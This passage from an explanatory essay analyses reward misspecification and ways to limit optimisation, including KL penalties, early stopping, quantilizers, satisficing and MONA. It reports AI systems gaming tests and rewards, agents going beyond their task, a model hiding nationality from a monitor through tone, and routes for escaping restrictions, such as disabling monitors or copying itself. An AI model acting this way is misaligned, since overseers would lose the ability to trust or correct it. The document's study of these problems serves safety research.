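The size of the requirement depends on the values used in the formula. The results below assume a threshold of 0.5 and an attainability of one in a billion. They are calculated from the formula because Marklund and colleagues do not work through these cases.

| Value of an arbitrary outcome (q) | D | Bits required, at least | Equivalent storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.33 bits | 2.3 billion | 0.3 gigabytes |
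| 2 to the power of −1,000,000 | About 500,000 bits | 500 trillion | About 60 terabytes |

The first requirement, 0.3 gigabytes, is about 50 million words of plain text. That would fit on a phone, but it is much more than developers collect by asking people to compare answers. One choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the 100,000 labelled pairs that Gao and colleagues used could supply at most 100,000 bits. The first case would need at least 23,000 times as many. The second would need at least 500 trillion choices, which nobody could collect.

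The conclusion therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and even more directly on attainability. If the most attainable outcome had a one in a thousand chance instead of one in a billion, the first case would need only about 2,300 bits, the size of a short paragraph.

Marklund and colleagues give a rougher estimate for the coding agent. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, which makes the total prohibitive. But the bound in their theorem depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one in full. If one outcome in a hundred were safe, picking out a safe one would take fewer than seven bits (calculated). The bound would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were correspondingly rare.

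Safe outcomes could be that rare, since most random strings of sensor readings are noise and only a minute fraction would describe a working grid. But an agent cannot produce most of that noise, so the relevant fraction is the share of safe outcomes among those it could reach, which nobody has estimated.

The theorem also gives only a necessary condition. A proxy that contains enough bits can still be unsafe if they are the wrong ones.

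### Whether the theorem's assumptions hold

#### Independent rewards

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, an agent that learns that one blackout is terrible can infer nothing about a blackout that starts a minute later. Real preferences are not independent like this, and reward models work only because they generalise from one case to similar ones.

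Theorem 2 partly fixes the problem by dividing outcomes into known cells. It assumes that all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward and that the true rewards of different cells remain independent. An agent can then generalise perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The bound keeps the same form, but attainability is now the chance that a capable agent could bring about some outcome in the cell.

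This could greatly reduce the requirement, because an agent only has to reach any one outcome in the cell, but Marklund and colleagues argue that it need not. They consider an environment with no randomness, in which similar outcomes are equally attainable, so either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is. The cell is then exactly as hard to attain as any single outcome in it, and the bound doesn't change.

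That assumption is doubtful for their own example. An exact history of the grid includes what every user will type, which an agent cannot usually choose. One history may be attainable while another is not, even if they differ only in whether an engineer sends a request at 10:03 or 10:04. If a cell held 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable with a chance of one in a billion, the chance that at least one was attainable would be about one in a million, and the first case in the table would need 2.3 million bits. With a million outcomes in a cell, it would need about 2,300 (both calculated). Full independence within a cell is no more realistic than perfect agreement, so the truth is probably somewhere between, which leaves the bound uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

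Generalisation between cells would weaken the bound further. For example, a person who dislikes blackouts in hospitals will probably dislike them in schools too. Marklund and colleagues leave such generalisation to future work.

Both theorems also assume that which outcomes are attainable has no bearing on which are good. People have spent centuries arranging the world so that what ordinarily happens is tolerable, which suggests that easily reached outcomes are better than average. This offers limited reassurance, because the argument concerns a system that can pass over those outcomes to reach the one with the highest score.

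#### Whether pretraining text supplies the bits

Language models train on trillions of words of human writing, much of it about what people want, fear and regret. In the first case, even a small fraction of that text could hold the required information. The second case is harder, because 60 terabytes of plain text is about ten trillion words, and only part of any text is informative about preferences. Repeated text adds little information, and people have written almost nothing about outcomes nobody has imagined.

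The text describes the world as well as people's preferences, so it concentrates on things that could happen. A proxy that draws on it doesn't have to cover every contingency blindly. This is another advantage that the theorem leaves out, because its model assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy contains no further information about the environment.

However, information in a model's training text matters only if it gets into the objective. A reward model built from a pretrained network may inherit much of the network's information about people. A checker that runs a program against a set of tests inherits none of it, even if the agent it scores was trained on many books on ethics. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a post on the EA Forum, makes the related point that an AI that learns human values does not automatically adopt them as its targets. Pretraining therefore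 weakens the claim that designers cannot supply enough information, but whether they do depends on how they train the system afterwards.

#### Frozen models

Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. This claim covers objectives, not necessarily the models trained on them. The theorem concerns an agent that learns its environment and then maximises the proxy, while developers usually train a model with reinforcement learning, stop early and deploy it with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective when people use it.

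A frozen system might still behave like a true maximiser. The Hugging Face attack suggests that it could, but the effect of strict instructions on GPT-5's cheating is some evidence against this. Marklund and colleagues call for research into when frozen systems are safe. Without that research, the theorem describes what would follow if training produced a true maximiser, but not how likely that is.

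#### Objectives that change during use

The theorem also assumes that the designer specifies the proxy once and never revises it. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption by letting the agent keep learning what people want. The designer could give feedback while watching the agent work, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and gather evidence from its surroundings.

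In the simple case with groups, a designer who could wait to learn which group was attainable would not need a plan covering all the others. The factor of a billion would disappear, and the bound would fall to 2.3 bits in the first case and about 60 kilobytes in the second (calculated). This reduction is the main reason to doubt that the theorem applies to a system under continuous supervision.

For feedback to work, people must be able to judge a proposed outcome before the agent makes it irreversible, and they may not understand what a far more capable system is proposing. The system may also optimise for the feedback itself. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that continually training a system on human approval amounts to asking it to maximise human approval over the long term. A system that could deceive or manipulate its supervisors would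 then have a reason to do so. Updating on feedback helps as long as the people giving it remain independent of the system they are judging.

### Why simple models cannot settle the question

Marklund and colleagues assume that most extreme outcomes are terrible when they take the primordial value to be close to zero; they do not prove it. Kovarik and colleagues ask what a model would need before researchers could use it to test such a claim.

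Kovarik and colleagues define *extinction-level Goodhart's law* as the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal specification to the extreme would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. This is a "weak" version because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. Someone can accept it and still think that the risk from AI is small, since it does not specify how much optimisation is enough or whether any real system could supply it. It covers more goals than Marklund and colleagues' theorem because it includes deontological ones.

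The argument they examine closely resembles the five premises. People can't specify their values exactly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. A system with a misspecified goal has an incentive to disrupt its surroundings, since almost anything can serve as raw material. Humans depend on those surroundings, so enough disruption would kill them.

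The last step in the argument is that restrictions will, by default, fail against a sufficiently powerful agent. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade someone outside to carry out its plans, build a second robot from its own parts, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had thought of. A real restriction would be less silly, but each route has a serious counterpart, such as copying software to another computer or disabling a monitoring system.

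To judge whether a model can test this argument, Kovarik and colleagues compare it with an argument about a rocket. Suppose someone claims that a rocket aimed straight at the Moon will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot test that claim, however precise it is about the rocket. In the same way, a model that could test the extinction argument has to contain the things the argument relies on:

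- The things people care about must be made of simpler parts. A model with one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm" assumes away the difficulty of specifying values.
- The agent must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- There must be at least one of the four ways round restrictions.

The model's builders must also have tried to represent reality reasonably accurately. For a rigorous proof, experts must be able to work out near-optimal strategies as well. Familiar environments each lack something:

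| Environment | What it lacks |
|---|---|
| CoastRunners | An outcome that could stand for extinction, since a crash could at most represent the captain's death |
| Gather Town, a site for virtual conferences | Objects that an agent can take apart |
| A model of Earth built in the game Minecraft | Ways round restrictions on the agent |
| The real world | Any prospect of finding the best strategy and proving that it is best |

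Marklund and colleagues' model also falls short by this standard. Its outcomes are labels with numbers attached, and it leaves out human needs such as air and farmland, so it cannot explain why an arbitrary extreme outcome would be bad for people. This abstraction also makes it possible to solve the model mathematically.

Every condition that makes a model more informative also makes it harder to analyse. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all of them would be too complex for rigorous proof. The alternative, experimenting with increasingly powerful AI, would increase the risk being studied if that risk exists. They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to establish whether the danger is real.

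That conclusion should not make anyone more confident in catastrophe, because being hard to test does not make a claim more likely to be true. It also makes a clean refutation unlikely. Kovarik and colleagues do allow that the question could be broken into parts simple enough to study separately. Marklund and colleagues' theorem works well as one such part. It gives the amount of information a safe objective needs if arbitrary outcomes are bad, but does not establish that they are.

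### Objections and replies

#### A general intelligence would have common sense

Mitchell, a computer scientist, objects that Russell's climate system could not surpass people in general wisdom and social skill yet lack the common sense to see that they do not want to die. She argues that emotions, desires and a sense of self cannot easily be separated from the rest of human intelligence. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would acquire its objectives along with its other qualities by being embedded in human society, and its values and social judgement would temper how it pursued those objectives. She says she can't prove this. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 talk in which she called the opposing view the "dumb superintelligence" myth.

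She objects to combining the second and third premises. If she is right, a system capable enough to be dangerous cannot pursue a crude objective to the end.

The usual reply is that the argument doesn't depend on the system misunderstanding anyone. An agent in Marklund and colleagues' model could know the true reward function perfectly and would still maximise the proxy, because the proxy is its objective. Similarly, a confidence trickster can have excellent social judgement and use it to rob people. Mitchell therefore needs the stronger claim that a system which learns human values well enough to be generally intelligent will also act on them.

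This stronger claim has some support. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, notes that language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human text. This makes it more likely that the same concepts will shape their motivations, though he accepts that a system can understand a concept without being moved by it. The Hugging Face agents that knowingly went beyond their task are an example of this. Mitchell's objection gives a reason to expect fewer absurd misreadings of instructions, but it does not show that a capable system cannot have a bad objective.

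#### A system can care about actions as well as outcomes

In his response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Carlsmith grants much of the argument. He accepts, at least for the sake of discussion, that a world optimised extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term values would be roughly worthless to humans. He also finds it plausible that current training methods produce motives that are strange in some ways. The book argues that such motives would lead a superintelligence to take over the world.

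He objects to the second premise. Designers can aim for a system that follows instructions and rejects options for seizing power because of the kind of action they involve, rather than build one whose long-term goals are good enough to optimise without limit. An agent with a rule against lying checks whether each possible action involves a lie. It doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, so it may refuse to lie now even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later.

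Such a system could still pursue results. If its owner told it to make money without breaking the law, it would plan ahead to make money, but only because planning was part of following the instruction, and it would obey the law for the same reason. Carlsmith thinks this kind of safety tolerates more error than safety that depends on getting long-term values exactly right. An image classifier can recognise cats in an inhuman way, and fail on pictures designed to fool it, but still be reliable enough for ordinary use. Similarly, a system's concept of honesty could differ slightly from the human one without making the system dangerous in the situations it actually meets.

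He describes two main problems with relying on such rules. The first is the *nearest unblocked neighbour*. If a system has a powerful long-term goal and a rule against lying, it may look for a way to take power that doesn't involve lying. Adding more rules only leads it to another method that they don't forbid. This is another case of over-optimisation, with the rules as the proxy for acceptable behaviour.

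The second is *weight*. A rule with too little weight will be overridden when the stakes are high, but one that outweighs everything else may make the system useless. For example, a system with an absolute rule against lying could focus entirely on reducing the chance that anything it says counts as a lie. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a bad idea, so designers would have to find the right weight between these extremes.

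Yudkowsky makes a more theoretical argument that advanced agents will come to maximise a single consistent goal, because agents that don't can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off with no benefit in return. Carlsmith doubts that much follows from this about real systems. An agent that refuses to lie can have consistent preferences at each moment, even though no single goal explains its choices over time. Any disadvantage from inconsistency may also be too small to matter compared with an agent's other abilities.

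Carlsmith's argument is the stronger one in that exchange, but the two practical problems remain. They are most serious for a system with so many ways to take power that a few rules could not cover them all. His case is therefore strongest for systems of intermediate capability under real external restrictions, which have fewer ways to take power. He says that relying on strange motives to restrain smarter-than-human systems "seems extremely dangerous".

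#### People can inspect and retrain AI systems

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's essay *AI is easy to control* (2023) puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Steven Byrnes, a much more pessimistic AI safety researcher, reports that figure in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Belrose and Pope's argument bears on the first and fifth premises. Developers can directly adjust the network inside an AI system, which no one can do to another person's brain, and can also reset its memory and run the same experiment many times. Belrose and Pope expect even superhuman AI to remain more controllable than humans for the foreseeable future, because each generation of controllable systems can help control the next.

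One reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, accepts that having a model's weights is a reason for hope, but stresses the large gap between having them and understanding what they do. Research on this has been slow. Developers can change a model's behaviour without understanding the model, as they do whenever they train one, but they then depend on tests to find out what changed.

Byrnes's own reply is that when systems keep learning after deployment, an experiment on today's version may not apply after a year of use. In the discussion below Byrnes's post, Belrose answers that developers can let a system learn in different environments during testing and observe the results. This is a sensible answer for changes that show up in a test, but it works less well for situations that no one can stage safely, such as a real opportunity to escape control.

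The most important disagreement is over the step from one generation to the next. A commenter in the same discussion distinguishes two kinds of control. If each generation shares its makers' aims, it can reliably help produce a successor that does too. If monitoring and safeguards merely prevent a generation from causing harm, developers can get useful work from it, but it may not help produce a successor that shares their aims. Systems smarter than humans could behave well until their tasks became too hard for people to check, and only then act on other aims. The commenter still sees a good deal of promise in using roughly human-level systems for safety research.

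Belrose and Pope give good reasons to expect developers to correct many faults, and the fall in detected cheating between some recent models is consistent with that. But their estimate of 1 percent also requires the corrections to keep working on systems that people can no longer evaluate directly. According to the replies, this is the step that lacks an adequate argument.

#### Warning signs would come first

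Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* directly disputes the fifth premise. It grants for the sake of argument that a general superintelligence might emerge, but maintains that any path from there to extinction would pass several checkpoints, which would show people when the hypothetical risk had become pressing.

The formal version cannot address this, because in it the agent selects a policy and an outcome follows, with no chance for anyone to intervene. In reality, a system that needed money, computers or human help would have to acquire them over time, and its early attempts might fail where people could see them. The Hugging Face attack was a warning of this sort, and it led to an outside investigation while the damage was still limited.

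A warning sign helps only if people recognise it and then change what they are doing. Later models may hide the signs better, as METR fears, or act too fast for anyone to respond, as Wiener worried. The fifth premise is therefore least plausible for a system that has to gather power slowly and in view of others, and more plausible for one that starts with broad access or can copy itself onto other computers before anyone reads the logs.

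## Limiting how hard a system optimises

The argument for catastrophe concerns a system that maximises its proxy without restraint, but developers can limit how hard a system optimises. They can penalise it for departing from familiar behaviour, end its training early, have it pick at random among good options, tell it to accept an adequate result, or train it to ignore distant rewards. These methods are meant to keep the system in the range where the proxy still works, but they do not correct the proxy's flaws.

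### Charging for distance from a base policy

The KL penalty that Gans uses keeps a language model close to a base policy, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The new policy maximises

average proxy score − c × KL(new policy ‖ base policy).

The coefficient c sets how heavily the objective penalises moving away from the base policy. When the system makes a single choice among answers, the best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(proxy score/c), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It therefore stays close to the base policy when c is large, and increasingly favours the highest-scoring answers as c shrinks.

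In Gans's three-answer example, a rare "hack" has the highest proxy score and the lowest quality. The penalty gives these results there (calculated from his numbers):

| Coefficient c | Share of answers that are hacks | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.743 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 |

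The penalty helps a lot if c is about right, but the proxy score alone does not show which row is best, because it rises all the way down the table.

#### Which distance to penalise

KL divergence is also rather insensitive to rare behaviour becoming less rare. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend replacing it with the chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster when a policy does things that the base policy almost never does. Two changes in behaviour show the difference (calculated; the last column is the square root, which is what their penalty uses):

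| Change from the base policy | KL divergence (nats) | Root of chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| A common answer goes from 50% to 90% | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| A very rare answer goes from one in a million to one in a hundred | 0.08 | 10 |

Of the two changes, making the rare answer ten thousand times more likely incurs the smaller KL penalty, but it should incur the larger one if the danger lies in answers nobody has seen.

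Laidlaw and colleagues chose chi-squared because it comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen, even though nobody has measured it. In Gans's example, r is 0.88. A policy that gives the good answer 96 percent of the time and the hack 4 percent has a guaranteed average quality of at least 0.83 and an actual average of 0.88. A policy that always gives the hack has a guaranteed average of at least 0.37 and an actual average of 0.40 (all calculated). The bound is informative for both policies, at least in this example.

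The developer needs to know r to use the guarantee, and r must be the correlation over everything the base policy does, including things it does rarely. The guarantee is also lost for any policy that does something the base policy never does, because the divergence is then infinite.

#### Actions or situations

The usual KL penalty compares what two policies would do in the same situation, which is enough for a chatbot that answers one prompt. But an agent that takes many steps can stay close to the base policy at every step and still end up in a very different state. In a simulation of a patient with diabetes, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy that tended to give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision. Over time, the patient's glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

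They therefore penalise differences in the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. They also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee anything about the true reward in general. Their experiments used three of the simulations from Pan and colleagues, a language model, and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. Higher scores are better, and each figure is the median true reward over five training runs:

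| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy performed far worse than its base policy. Either penalty prevented most of that damage, but in the pandemic and glucose simulations the penalty on actions did not really improve on doing nothing. The language model's two penalties differ only in the type of divergence they use, since actions and occupancy coincide there.

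These figures are somewhat too favourable to all the penalties, because they come from the best coefficient for each method, and finding it requires the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did find that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients, which matters more to a developer who has to guess the coefficient. The penalty also limited performance in the pandemic simulation, where a policy trained directly on the true reward scored −2.65 and the penalised policy achieved only about a tenth of that possible gain (calculated).

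### When to stop training

Ending training early is simpler than penalising distance, but it requires choosing when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule that provably stops training before the true reward starts to fall.

In the geometric argument, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function has one direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ.

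Training first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, where it gains less proxy reward for the same distance and can move away from the true objective. Each further face changes the policy's direction again, so this risk grows as training continues.

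Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, and training is currently moving at an angle φ from the proxy's direction. In the worst case, it is moving at φ + θ from the true reward's direction, and the true reward falls once that sum passes 90 degrees. The developer can't see the true reward but can measure how much the proxy reward rises per unit of distance. The rule is to stop training when this rate falls below sin θ times its value in the proxy's own direction. If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop when the rate falls below half that value.

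Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small artificial environments, mostly grids, trees and random networks of states, with randomly generated rewards. As they optimised the proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of their experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls. The 19.3 percent figure does not estimate how often this happens with real proxies, because the random proxies ranged from very accurate to nearly unrelated to the true reward.

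The stopping rule also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule is pessimistic by design, because it stops as soon as any true reward consistent with θ would fall, although most of the others would still be rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was more accurate.

The practical difficulty is estimating θ. If the developer's estimate is too high, training stops too soon and only performance suffers, but if it is too low, the guarantee fails and the result can be as bad as without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data, or directly from an expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement. For a language model, even calculating the distances would take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

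Aouad and colleagues' limit on how much optimisation the preference data can support gives a rough check on any choice of stopping point.

### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits optimisation by choosing its actions at random. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as an alternative to agents that always take the best-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with such agents by describing a system that is built to make money on the stock market and does not account for whether it causes a crash.

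A quantilizer with a fraction q works as follows:

1. Take a base policy that people consider reasonably safe, such as a model of how human traders behave.
2. Rank its possible actions by proxy score.
3. Keep the top-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to how likely the base policy was to take it.

With q = 0.01, a program could approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 actions from the base policy and picking one at random from the ten that score best. At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximiser over the actions the base policy might take.

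#### The bound on harm

The actions that survive step 3 had a total probability of q and now have a total probability of 1, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. No action's probability increases by more than this factor, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. If the base policy has a one in a million chance of causing a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten thousand chance.

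The designers do not need to know what the harm is or include it in the proxy. The bound requires only that harm is never negative, so that good luck in one case cannot cancel a disaster in another. *explained simply quantilizers*, a discussion on LessWrong, treats the related optimality result as the important part of Taylor's work. If designers can specify a policy they know is safe, but know nothing else about the possible costs, they might as well use something like a quantilizer.

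Gans's example shows what this does to average quality (calculated from his numbers):

| Fraction q | Share of answers that are hacks | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

At q = 0.5, the quantilizer discards every mediocre answer and only doubles the share of hacks, from 2 to 4 percent. Below about q = 0.064, it does worse than the base policy. At q = 0.02, the bound still holds, but it allows hacks to become 50 times as common, so every answer could be a hack.

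Picking the best of n answers has a similar bound, since an answer must be drawn to win, and n draws make it at most n times as likely to be drawn. But average quality is lower than the quantilizer's for the same bound. Choosing the better of two answers can at most double the share of hacks, the same limit as the quantilizer at q = 0.5, but its average quality is only 0.81 (calculated) because it still gives a mediocre answer whenever both draws are mediocre.

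#### Unsafe base policies

The guarantee depends on how safe the base policy is. If human traders had a one in a hundred chance of causing a crash, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one every time and still satisfy the guarantee.

*when to use quantilization*, another LessWrong post, gives a reason to expect that human behaviour is often a workable base. People who write a reward function may overlook some failures, but they are unlikely to overlook mistakes they often make themselves. The proxy would then penalise common errors, and the errors it missed would be rare in the base policy. This is plausible for a skilled person doing a familiar job, but less so for a language model that imitates a large part of the internet, because it imitates a lot of behaviour that its designers would never engage in and may not have thought to penalise.

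A safe base policy may also be useless. If human researchers would find a particular cure for cancer once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer based on their behaviour needs a q of about one in a billion to propose it reliably, and its bound then allows up to a billion times as much harm as the researchers would cause. Quantilizers can pick out the better actions among those people already take, but their guarantee becomes too weak to be useful when a task requires something people would almost never do.

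#### Repeated use

The bound covers only one choice, so the risk it allows accumulates over repeated choices. A trading system with a one in ten thousand risk of a crash each day has about a 2.5 percent chance of a crash over 250 trading days.

A quantilizer can increase the risk of harm more when the harm requires several steps, because the increases in probability at each step multiply. Suppose that a crash needs a particular kind of trade on five days in a row, and that the base policy makes such a trade on one day in a hundred, independently each time. The base policy's chance of completing the sequence over a given five days is one in ten billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make each trade ten times as likely, which raises the chance to one in 100,000, a 100,000-fold increase (calculated).

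Designers can avoid this by ranking complete plans instead of daily trades, so that the factor of 1/q applies once, but this weakens the selection. A system that picks from the top 1 percent of year-long plans makes any plan at most 100 times as likely. That is equivalent to a factor of about 1.02 per trading day (calculated), so the system would behave almost exactly like its base policy.

### Stopping at "good enough"

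The simplest idea is to ask for an adequate result instead of the best one. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*. Its effect depends on what has to be adequate.

Bostrom's system with a target of one million paperclips has no limit on the effort it puts into this bounded goal, because it maximises the probability of success. If it is 99 percent sure of its count, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the next three recounts add 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009 percentage points to that probability. The gain never reaches zero, so the system never has a reason to stop.

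One reply is to limit the required probability of success as well. A system that needs only a 99 percent chance of success gains nothing from another recount once it reaches that threshold. This removes the incentive for endless checking, but it doesn't favour modest plans over drastic ones. Buying wire and bending it might give a 99 percent chance of success, but so might seizing every steel mill in the country. If both plans meet the threshold, the objective gives the system no reason to prefer the modest one.

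Another response is to penalise effort. If each recount lowers the system's score by the equivalent of 0.05 percentage points, the system recounts twice and stops. But the penalty is itself a proxy. If it is based only on the system's own electricity use, the system can reduce the penalty by getting someone else's computers to do the counting.

Burden's doubt also applies here, since real systems may not maximise a probability. A model that has learned from examples of completed work has also learned roughly when people stop. A system that mostly imitates is therefore less likely to keep checking endlessly, though further training on a checked result could weaken its habit of stopping.

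Satisficing works best when the system searches for an adequate option where a person would look. In Gans's example, a system could draw answers from the base policy and accept the first with a proxy score of at least 0.6. Both the good answer and the hack pass, but the good answer is far more common, so average quality is 0.88. If the designer raised the standard to 0.63, only the hack would pass and average quality would fall to 0.4 (both averages are calculated). A safe standard is therefore one that ordinary behaviour meets fairly often. A satisficer that uses such a standard and searches this way is in effect a quantilizer.

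### Training for short horizons

Some of the worst ways to exploit a proxy take several steps, such as weakening a test and then passing it. Karwowski and colleagues found that over-optimisation was less severe in agents trained to give most weight to immediate reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built on this idea with a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*).

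Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises its reward now plus the rewards it can expect later. MONA drops the later rewards and maximises

immediate reward + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing how things turn out. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step. If step one makes cheating possible at step three, the reward at step three does not reinforce step one.

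Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control all its future situations and rewards, whereas MONA limits that incentive to the current ones. A MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

#### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, each of which allowed a multi-step hack. Both methods used the same rewards within each setting.

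In the first setting, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid, correct tests, but not for how well they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward and wrote better code. The starting model was already good at such problems, so the researchers had to prompt it to act as a bad programmer, which they think affected its learning in subtle ways.

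The loan setting tested for hidden reasoning. A model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The ordinarily trained model barely set off the monitor, but it scored higher than was possible without using nationality, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. For one applicant whose income barely exceeded her expenses, it described the finances favourably when she was Welsh and critically when the researchers changed her to English. When they swapped nationalities across the data, the ordinary model's performance collapsed and the MONA model's did not change. The MONA model scored about as well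 as a fair decision-maker could.

The monitor mattered very little. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still hid the information, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The last setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then detect it and end the task. An agent with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in, collecting the reward twice, which the fully short-sighted MONA agent did not do. Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon and added errors to the overseer's approval. If approval was poor, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors it could do the task without hacking at some horizon.

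#### Where it fails

Hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan setting, approval depended on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the agent's summary of the application. The agent learned to signal nationality to that copy through the summary's tone. This result rules out some of the most convenient ways to automate approval.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that take one step. In the programming setting, the model could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that overseers can detect such hacks more easily, provided each step is small enough for them to evaluate. MONA does not reduce the optimisation pressure on each step, so it needs to be combined with other methods.

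MONA also makes agents less capable. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. Go has an exact objective, so a baffling move that wins is a good move, but when the objective is an imperfect proxy, people cannot easily tell a brilliant strategy from a hack. Farquhar and colleagues think the added safety justifies the loss of ability only for much more capable systems, and they do not recommend MONA for today's systems.

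### Whether some limit always helps

All of these methods have a setting that can be too loose or too tight. Marklund and colleagues' main theorem is that a safe proxy may need an enormous amount of information. They also prove that there is a useful setting between too loose and too tight, a result they call Goldilocks' Law.

They start with the best uninformed policies, whose average result is the contemporary value, the baseline for the world before any AI. The agent then chooses a probability for each of these policies so as to maximise

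λ × expected proxy reward − KL(chosen probabilities ‖ equal probabilities).

Here λ is the optimisation pressure, which corresponds to 1/c in the earlier penalty. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits of information the designer can supply, there is some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The proof requires only that the starting policies have some chance of differing in true value, since there is nothing to gain by choosing among equally good policies.

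The reason is easiest to see when λ is tiny and the agent shifts only a little probability from policies with low proxy scores to those with high ones. If proxy and true value are positively correlated across the starting policies, this shift raises the average true value by roughly λ times their covariance. The harm from extreme choices appears only with larger shifts. In Gans's example, the covariance is about 0.01, and a pressure of 1 raises quality by about 0.01, from 0.743 to 0.753 (calculated). A proxy needs very little information to correlate slightly with true value, so a small gain is available almost however poor the designer's information is.

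This result proves that a good combination of proxy and optimisation pressure exists, but it gives no way to find one, and the gain could be too small to notice. It is therefore weaker than the claim that limited AI is safe and useful. It also does not guarantee that every proxy has a helpful level of pressure. Optimising a proxy that is negatively correlated with the true objective makes things worse from the first step.

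In Marklund and colleagues' model, the agent keeps its full knowledge of the environment, and the penalty restricts only how far the agent pursues the proxy. The theorem therefore supports limits on optimisation pressure, although Marklund and colleagues describe it as a result about constraining capabilities. It has no variable for the number of domains a system covers, so it offers no evidence either way on whether a narrow system is safer than a general one.

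### Finding the breaking point

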